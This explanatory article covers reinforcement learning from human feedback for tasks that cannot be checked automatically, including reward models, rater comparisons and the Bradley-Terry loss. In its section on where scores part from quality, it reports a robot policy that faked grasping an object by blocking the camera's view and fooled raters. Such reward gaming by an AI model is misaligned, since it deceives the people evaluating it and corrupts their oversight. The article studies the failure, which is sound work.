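# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on tasks that cannot be checked automatically

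## The problem of training on tasks that cannot be checked automatically

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mainly where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. People compare a limited number of answers, and a second neural network learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method worked for simulated robots and video games, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions.

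### Tasks with and without a checker

A program can check an answer to 17 × 24 by comparing it with 408, the only correct answer. The request "write a joke about pelicans", an example from Andrej Karpathy's video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), has no single correct answer. A program could check that a joke mentions a pelican and has fewer than fifty words, but not whether it is funny.

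*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls a task verifiable when an answer can be objectively measured against a definitive ground truth, as with a mathematical solution or executable code, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. Subjectivity is the usual obstacle to automatic checking, but probably not the only one. It is also hard to write a program that decides whether a summary misstates an article, even though that is largely a matter of fact. A broader definition is therefore more useful, in which a task is non-verifiable when no program can reliably decide whether an answer is good.

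Many tasks can be only partly checked automatically. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that fails a public test is almost certainly faulty, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. Checkers also don't have to be simple rules. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and language models as verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a verifier, the developers used a learned reward model.

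People often ask language models for work that cannot be checked automatically. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers typed into an early OpenAI system. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification or question answering, which automatic metrics handle more easily. But much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning has come on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026).

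### Two ways to train a policy

A language model takes in a text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. Drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step produces a complete answer. The probability of that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens in order. The policy π is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, which shifts probability from some answers to others.

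Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. People write example answers, and each update makes those answers more probable. For the pelican task, somebody has to write good jokes, which is harder than recognizing them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective also does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. The objective also rewards the policy for imitating poor examples along with good ones.

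Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Over many prompts, this raises the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers. The scoring rule for the sum is one line of code that returns 1 if the answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. Code like this can't score the joke, so the reward has to come from something else.

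Researchers had tried using formulas to score outputs on such tasks. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Critics had found that it correlates poorly with human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues report that people judged summaries to be better when they were optimized for a learned model of human preferences than when they were optimized for ROUGE.

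### The cost of asking people directly

A person could supply the reward by reading every joke. Karpathy works through what that would take, using what he calls "cartoon numbers", which illustrate the scale and describe no actual training run. Suppose that training consists of 1,000 updates, that each update uses 1,000 prompts, and that the policy writes 1,000 answers to each prompt. The number of human judgments is then

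1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000.

Nobody can get around this by scoring the jokes in advance, because each update changes the policy and the policy then writes different jokes.

RLHF uses a reward model in place of the rater. The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, and it is trained so that its scores agree with people's preferences. In Karpathy's illustration, raters see 1,000 prompts with five jokes each, or 5,000 jokes in total, and rank each set of five from best to worst. Each ranking shows which joke the rater preferred in ten different pairs, so the raters produce 10,000 comparisons. The reward model can then score the billion jokes without further human effort.

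Published experiments show a smaller saving. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on 2 million answers per run, scored by a reward model. Their raters picked the best of four answers about 5,000 times for style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, and about 60,000 times for summaries. The reward model therefore scored about 400 answers for each human choice on the style tasks and about 33 on summaries. How much human work a reward model saves evidently depends on how hard the preference is to learn.

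### The procedure in order

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. They fine-tuned it on people's example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then followed the steps that are common to most later work.

1. **Sample answers.** The policy writes several answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used between four and nine.
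2. **Collect comparisons.** Raters rank the answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, and the team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
3. **Fit the reward model.** Training adjusts the network so that the answer a rater preferred gets a higher score than the one the rater passed over. The size of the score has no meaning on its own; the difference between two scores serves to predict which answer a rater would choose.
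4. **Train the policy against the reward model.** The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgments. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy, its state before reinforcement learning began.
5. **Check with people again.** Raters compare the trained policy's answers with those of other models. The team can also collect comparisons on the new answers, refit the reward model and repeat the cycle.

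The last step is the real test, since a rise in the reward model's score shows only that the optimization worked. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Part of that gain comes from training on example answers and part from training on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues better isolate the effect of the comparisons. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a policy about ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

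Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of raters whose judgments trained it. A good result shows that the policy satisfies those raters, but not that their judgments capture what the researchers wanted.

### Origins in simulated robots and Atari games

The procedure took its modern form in work by OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Others had already learned rewards from human preferences, but on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues, whose tasks had about four degrees of freedom, and scaled it up to more complex tasks.

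In the experiments, the policy controlled a simulated robot or played a video game. A rater watched two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy trained on rewards from the current reward model, raters compared pairs of clips, and the reward model trained on their judgments.

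To measure success, the researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the policy. On eight simulated-robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task trained the policy to perform nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons improved the policy substantially in most games, but in Q\*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of reinforcement learning with the true reward, apparently because raters rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, whereas random exploration seldom gets past one. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

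The researchers then trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which no reward function existed. They used about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. In that time, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

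People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model reduced the human input needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. They estimate that an Atari game cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, so further savings in human time would have mattered little. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, one person working nonstop would need between 95 and 160 years to make the billion judgments in Karpathy's illustration.

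The move to language models took two years. Ziegler and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 as the policy and asked raters to judge passages of text. After the policy was trained on 5,000 human choices, raters preferred its story continuations to those of the original model 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts, gathered 64,832 comparisons and worked more closely with their raters. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers asked for.

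### Where the score can part from quality

A high score means that a network predicts raters would like an answer. This prediction may not match the answer's quality because raters can misjudge answers, one score stands for many people whose preferences differ, and the network can mispredict raters' judgments of unfamiliar answers.

Raters misjudged results in the earliest experiments. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and raters approved. A perfect model of those raters would have made the same mistake. OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. A similar problem may have affected the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' models, which mostly copied sentences from the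 source. Some raters checked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to a baseline that simply copied the first three sentences.

Even with better raters, people would still want different things. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be error and some a difference in taste, but the reward model gives each answer one number either way. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters inside it. The small drop suggests that the models generalize within that pool of contractors, but it is little evidence about people unlike them. The researchers state that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves. *Open Problems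 and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

A reward model can mispredict ratings even when raters are right and agree, because it was trained on only a sample of possible answers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the resulting policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it favors whatever scores well, including answers whose score is a mistake. Collecting new comparisons during training helps. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries, raters preferred a policy whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the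 original policy's answers. On their style tasks, which needed far less data, the two approaches did about equally well.

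## Asking people to compare answers instead of writing them

Before training a reward model, a developer has to decide what to ask raters to do. Raters can write an answer, score an existing one, choose the better of two, or rank several. These tasks take different amounts of time and yield different information. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train on relative judgments and sometimes keep scores as supplementary data.

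### Example answers, scores, comparisons and rankings

An example answer provides the most information because the policy can imitate every word, but it is slow to write and its quality depends on how well the rater writes. Language models have since taken over much of this work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that stronger models now write better example answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human comparisons have kept more of their value. Academic studies have found that comparisons made by models work about as well, but leading developers still treat human ones as a competitive advantage.

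A score from 1 to 5 requires the rater to read only one answer. It also records whether the answer is any good, which a comparison does not: a rater who picks the better of two bad jokes may find neither of them funny. The drawback is that raters use the scale differently. Suppose that a rater's score is the quality q that he or she sees in an answer plus a personal leniency b. Two scores from a harsh rater and a lenient one are then hard to combine, but within one rater's comparison of answers A and B the leniency cancels:

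(q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B

Comparing also seems easier. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy has raters order the jokes because people find that easier than giving precise scores. Some evidence for this comes from software engineering, where teams use units called story points to estimate how much effort a programming task will take. In experiments in *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), developers on average took less time to decide which of two tasks was bigger than to give one task a number, even though they had to read two descriptions instead of one. They were also more confident in their comparisons. However, being faster and more confident doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate, and estimating effort is quite different from judging prose.

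The easiest feedback to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from users on an answer. This score has only two levels and comes only from users who choose to give it. Some applications instead show users two answers and ask which they prefer.

Ranking answers takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking Karpathy's five jokes gives ten. To get the same ten comparisons from separate pairs, the rater would have to read twenty jokes instead of five.

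The ten pairs give less information than ten separate comparisons would, though. If joke A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third pair adds nothing. Ten separate choices could come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, while five jokes have only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. A rater who misses the point of one joke will also misplace it, which can spoil all four pairs that contain it. And all ten pairs reflect one person's taste on one prompt.

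When OpenAI trained its instruction-following models on rankings of four to nine answers, it at first split the rankings into pairs and shuffled them all together as if they were unrelated. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new answers. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

### Recognizing an answer that one could not write

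A person who cannot write a good poem may still recognize one. In people, this difference between the ability to judge and the ability to produce is called the generator-discriminator gap. If the gap is large, raters can compare answers to help train a policy on tasks they could not do well themselves, and the policy can learn to write better than they do. Imitation alone trains the policy to match the skill of the people who wrote its examples.

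Karpathy's "best guess" is that this gap may be most of the reason RLHF improves language models, but he says he does not know that anyone has firmly established the reason. Lambert also presents the greater ease of judging as an intuition about why the data works. Neural networks may have a similar gap, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The claim about people also has two parts: judging an answer may take less time than writing one, and it may produce fewer mistakes. Either could help a developer, because faster judgments allow more data to be collected for the same money and fewer mistakes make the data better.

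### The test on Reddit summaries

The best-known early demonstration on text is the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers chose not to train on the more common dataset of news articles because raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, which made the dataset a poor test.

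Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters' idea of quality differed from their own, so Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into training, selecting and managing raters. Before writing instructions, they compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The team paid raters by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

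For each comparison, raters first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. Raters then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. On one subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

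Both resulting policies beat the reference summaries, which the posters had written themselves. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65% of the time after a statistical correction for length. Without the correction, its win rate was about five points higher, because the policies wrote longer summaries and raters tended to prefer those. When raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 23% of the references, and 20% of the summaries from a model of the same size trained only to imitate examples.

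These results show that comparisons can take a policy beyond the examples it started from, but not how much of the gain comes from the gap between judging summaries and writing them. The raters did not write competing summaries, so nobody measured how well or how quickly they would have written them. The reference summaries were also a modest standard, because Reddit users had written them quickly for their own posts. A careful paid writer might have done better.

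The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, but no equivalent effort went into writing new, high-quality examples for the imitation model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required such examples and say that collecting them was too expensive. The extra human effort could therefore explain part of the advantage, as could the training method, since imitation also teaches a policy to copy weak examples. A cleaner experiment would give the same raters equal hours to write and to compare, then train one policy on each set of data.

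The judgments were not especially quick either. Even if the 64,832 comparisons took only 2,000 hours in total, each took nearly two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for the robot and game clips of Christiano and colleagues.

### Tasks on which judging is not easier

More recent studies have measured how accurately people judge and produce answers to the same kind of question. They use exam questions because measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so they are only indirect evidence about jokes and poems. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced at annotating data. The participants answered 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five Chinese exams, either from scratch or after reading and assessing two other people's worked answers.

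| Task | Accuracy, answering | Accuracy, judging two answers | Minutes, answering | Minutes, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| High-school mathematics | 66% | 83% | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Reasoning about figures | 65% | 75% | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Civil-service exam | 70% | 84% | 16.3 | 15.5 |

Accuracy rose on every task, but only Chinese reading became much faster. Accuracy may have risen simply because the judge could draw on two other people's work. Wen and colleagues also took the most common answer among five people who had worked alone, and its accuracy was within about three percentage points of a single judge's on every task, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pooling several people's work, although the judge needed only two earlier answers to match five people.

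A study of simpler problems found the opposite pattern, in which grading solutions was faster than solving problems but little or no more accurate. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 people in the United States to solve some school mathematics problems and grade solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8% correctly. They correctly graded 83.1% of sound solutions, 80.3% of solutions with a wrong answer and 74.5% of solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the fault was a missing step, they did little better than chance.

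The similar percentages probably overstate the graders' skill. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as right if it gave full marks to a sound solution or less than full marks to a faulty one. A coin toss would therefore be right half the time, while a guess at the solution to a word problem would almost never be right.

The two studies suggest that reading and checking take up much of the time that judging was supposed to save. A rater can read a joke in seconds, but comparing two twenty-page reports means reading forty pages. Even chatbot answers take a noticeable amount of reading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons collected by the chip company NVIDIA. The conversation leading up to the answers averaged 2,638 characters and each answer averaged 1,695, so a rater typically had to read about 6,000 characters,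 or roughly a thousand words, per comparison.

Comparing answers also takes more work when they make factual claims, because a false date reads as smoothly as a true one and the rater has to look it up. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the web but barred them from using language models. Raters paid per comparison have an incentive to skip the search, and skipping it favors answers that merely sound right.

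Agreement can also be poor when an answer needs interpretation. For *SCORE* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' answers, two people annotated each of 50 questions in a specialized field that included hazards such as ice storms and storm surges. Their ratings of the answers' relevance had a correlation of 0.22, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Their ratings of how well the answers used the supplied background material had a correlation of 0.35. The sample is small, but either set of ratings would have given a reward model little consistent judgment to learn from.

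Expert work raises a harder problem because the rater may be unable to judge the answer at all. Wen and colleagues gave participants questions from an exam for university students of English, which were too difficult for most of them. Working alone, they got 34% right. They reached 59% when judging answers from a small language model that was 52% accurate, and 67% with a larger model that was 66% accurate. The 67% was about double their score working alone, but less than two points above the larger model's own accuracy. The decline was smaller on difficult mathematics, where participants added seven points to the small model's accuracy and more than five to the larger one's. Still, raters' judgment is most useful in training when they can pick out the better answer from a policy that is already good, and on the English exam they could barely do this.

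Even experts cannot judge some advice at the time they rate it. Whether someone should change careers or try a new way of managing a chronic illness may become clear only months later, but the rater has to choose in minutes, so the comparison measures how sensible the advice sounds. OpenAI's instruction-following team had a similar problem when it asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful. Raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer, so the team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

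### Setting up the rating task

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing raters to suit the task. For NVIDIA's dataset, which more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. People with these qualifications are expensive and often scarce. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, typically with six weeks of deliveries, and warns that a larger share of the data is thrown away from early batches than from later ones. He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers to it, since people may favor an answer that agrees with them. Having someone else judge the answers avoids this but makes long conversations impractical to collect.

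The instructions then have to define "better". Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. Capturing the essence of the post came first, followed by clarity and accuracy, with style last. They gave raters no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other and expected them to learn how through practice and feedback.

One of their examples shows how much this leaves to the raters' judgment. A woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her situation but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. A stricter rule about accuracy would probably have reversed the result and trained the reward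 model to prefer the second summary.

Raters' standards can also shift during a project. To detect this, the team included comparisons between the same model's summaries and the references in most batches and tracked how often raters preferred each. The proportion stayed roughly constant.

On most rating forms, raters mark how much better the preferred answer is. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while a scale with an even number of points forces a choice. Raters for NVIDIA's dataset chose among six levels, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or declared neither answer valid. They also wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Averaging several raters' choices still produced ties, and Wang and colleagues left those pairs out of reward-model training.

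The strength of a preference is harder to interpret than its direction because raters use the strength scale differently, as they do with ordinary scores. In the NVIDIA data, raters from one vendor mostly chose a clear preference, while the average ratings from another vendor clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier prompts. Developers often train only on the direction of each preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that including even low-confidence comparisons improved their reward models.

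The choice of pairs affects how hard the comparisons are and how useful they are for training. Agreement in the Reddit project was about 85% when the most proficient raters compared a basic model's summary with a reference, and about 65% when the least proficient compared two summaries from the same trained policy. Easier pairs may be less useful because the reward model scores answers from the current policy during training. Lambert therefore recommends collecting comparisons on answers from that policy or a closely related one, while noting that the need for this is not well documented. NVIDIA's dataset pairs answers from 17 models, which suits a public resource better than training one particular policy.

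Developers can also choose the pairs that should improve the reward model most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists several criteria, including the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the questions and the effort needed to answer them. Christiano and colleagues, for example, favored pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan and picked whichever sources of summaries seemed useful at the time.

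The remaining decision is how many people should judge each pair. In the Reddit project, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If raters departed from the researchers' view independently and equally often on every pair, a majority of three would agree with it at the rate

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81.

The shortfall suggests that raters tend to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, which extra votes cannot fix. Stiennon and colleagues decided that a gain of five percentage points did not justify tripling the cost, so they usually bought one judgment per pair and spent the money on more pairs. About 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which was enough to monitor quality.

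Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected three to five judgments for each pair of answers. They kept the three that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement in the final dataset was 0.89 on a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Because this was calculated after filtering, it overstates how much the raters originally agreed. The filter also removes pairs on which people have good reasons to disagree, and there may be many of these in creative writing.

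## Building and testing the reward model

Once raters have made their comparisons, developers train a reward model to predict them. They usually start from a language model, because judging a summary draws on much of the same knowledge as writing one, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. The reward model can score any answer, including answers unlike those the raters saw, so developers test it before using it to train a policy.

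### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model passes a text through many layers, which produce a list of several thousand numbers for each token. The last layer, called the unembedding layer, converts this list into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine how probable each token is to come next. To build a reward model, developers remove the unembedding layer and add a much smaller one that converts the list into a single number:

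r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the list of numbers the network produces after processing the prompt x and the whole answer y, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the unembedding layer has about 205 million weights and its replacement has 4,096. Training sets these new weights and usually adjusts the layers below them too.

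*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) describes a reward model of this kind, built from OPT, a 13-billion-parameter language model. The researchers could not use GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface did not let outsiders add a layer to it. They also built a version that gave its verdict as a word, such as "Yes" or "No". Some later reward models write out a whole judgment before giving a verdict.

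The choice of starting model can matter a good deal. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many different starting models. Larger reward models generally scored better on their tests, but on mathematics those built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are good at mathematics, so skill at producing answers seems to carry over to scoring them.

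### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

The network has to output scores, but raters have supplied only choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analyzing paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score and that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

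Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

This is a strong assumption about raters. If they choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both score differences are 1, and the model must predict that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Real raters may not follow this pattern, and some sets of preferences cannot be represented by giving each answer a single score.

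Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the answer that the rater chose and y_l for the other one. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to work with and has its maximum at the same scores. Training software conventionally minimizes a quantity called the loss, so developers put a minus sign in front. For one comparison, the loss is

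loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) = log(1 + e^(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)))

The loss for the dataset is the average over all comparisons. A network that gives every answer the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so a useful reward model must have a lower loss than that on comparisons it has not trained on.

### One update on a pair of jokes

Suppose that a rater preferred the first of two pelican jokes, but the untrained reward model gives it 0.1 and the other joke 0.8. The difference is −0.7, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is

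sigmoid(−0.7) = 1 / (1 + e^0.7) ≈ 0.33

and the loss is −log 0.33, or about 1.10. This is worse than the 0.69 that equal scores would have given.

To find out which way to move each score, training software calculates how the loss changes when that score rises slightly. If p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, this slope is −(1 − p) for the preferred joke and +(1 − p) for the rejected one, or about −0.67 and +0.67 here. The loss falls equally fast whether the preferred joke's score rises or the rejected joke's score falls. If an update moved each score by half its slope, in the opposite direction, the preferred joke would go from 0.1 to about 0.43 and the rejected one from 0.8 to about 0.47. The predicted probability would rise to 0.49 and the loss would fall to 0.71. A few more updates on the same pair would put the preferred joke ahead.

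How much a pair changes the reward model depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. If the model already gives the rater's choice a 95% probability, the slope of the loss is only 0.05, so the pair hardly changes the model. If the model gives a high probability to the response the rater rejected, the slope is close to 1. This makes training efficient when the rater is right, but it also gives careless judgments a large influence.

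An update changes the scores by changing the network's weights. The same weights produce the scores of all other answers, so an update on two pelican jokes also slightly changes the scores of jokes about other birds. As a result, 10,000 comparisons can provide scores for a billion jokes, but one misleading pattern in the comparisons can also distort the scores of many answers.

### Why only differences within a prompt have meaning

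Adding 5 to the scores of both jokes would leave the difference, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged. The network may add a different amount for each prompt, and the comparisons would not correct this, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt. A pelican joke with a score of 5.2 could therefore be worse than a heron joke with a score of 0.4, if every pelican joke scores around 6 and every heron joke around 0.

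Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues addressed part of this by shifting all scores so that the human-written example answers averaged 0. The shift gives the scores a convenient zero point, but because it is the same for every prompt, it does not remove differences between prompts.

The size of the difference between two scores, unlike their level, has a meaning: it determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. If 73 of 100 raters choose joke A over joke B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 73%, which requires a difference of log(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 choose A, raising A's score further above B's always lowers the loss. Most projects collect only one judgment per pair, so every pair looks unanimous in the data. A network that trains on the same pairs several times can reduce its loss by memorizing them and widening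 the differences, which makes it overconfident about new pairs.

### The reward model behind InstructGPT

To train the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models, Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one ranking together to avoid overfitting. This also reduced computation, because the network had to process each answer only once, even though an answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. The team divided the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counted no more than a ranking of four. They dropped tied pairs.

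The team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of all sizes, including one with 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have required much more compute for reinforcement learning. In early experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to policies as strong as those from larger ones. It made little difference whether the reward model started from GPT-3, from the supervised policy or from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks. The number of passes over the data mattered more, and the team stopped after one because further passes quickly worsened predictions on new comparisons.

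That advice does not always hold. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, eight of the eighteen best combinations of starting model and data used two training passes. The right number of passes probably depends on the size and variety of the data, so developers have to find it by testing.

The reward model was useful before reinforcement learning began. Ouyang and colleagues used it to choose among supervised policies, because its scores predicted raters' preferences better than the supervised loss did. They also used its scores to decide the winner of a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to place before a prompt so that the original GPT-3 would follow instructions better.

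Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, trained with reinforcement learning, to those from the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as raters who had produced some. These comparisons measure the whole training procedure, so they do not show how good the reward model was.

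When collecting comparisons to train the reward model, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even if the reward model had predicted the training comparisons perfectly, its scores would have conflicted with the final raters' judgments of some answers.

### What rater agreement implies about accuracy

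A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that the rater chose. Guessing achieves 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% when predicting the choices of raters whose other comparisons were in their training data. Those raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but the closeness of the two figures does not show that the reward models were near the highest accuracy possible.

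Predicting a rater's choice is easier than getting two raters to agree, because both raters can depart from the usual opinion while the reward model can always go with it. Let q be the share of raters who would choose the more popular answer in a pair. The best possible prediction is always the more popular answer, which is right with probability q. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability

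q² + (1 − q)²

If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model predicts a single rater's choice 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two raters still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model also reaches only about 73%, because it can do no better than guess on the divided pairs.

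These two cases are the extremes, so an agreement rate of 72.6% puts the highest attainable accuracy between about 73% and 84%, provided that the raters are drawn at random from one pool and the pairs are of the same kind. The InstructGPT reward model could have been at its limit or more than ten percentage points below it. To find out which, OpenAI would have needed several judgments on each pair, which would have shown whether disagreement was spread evenly or concentrated on some pairs.

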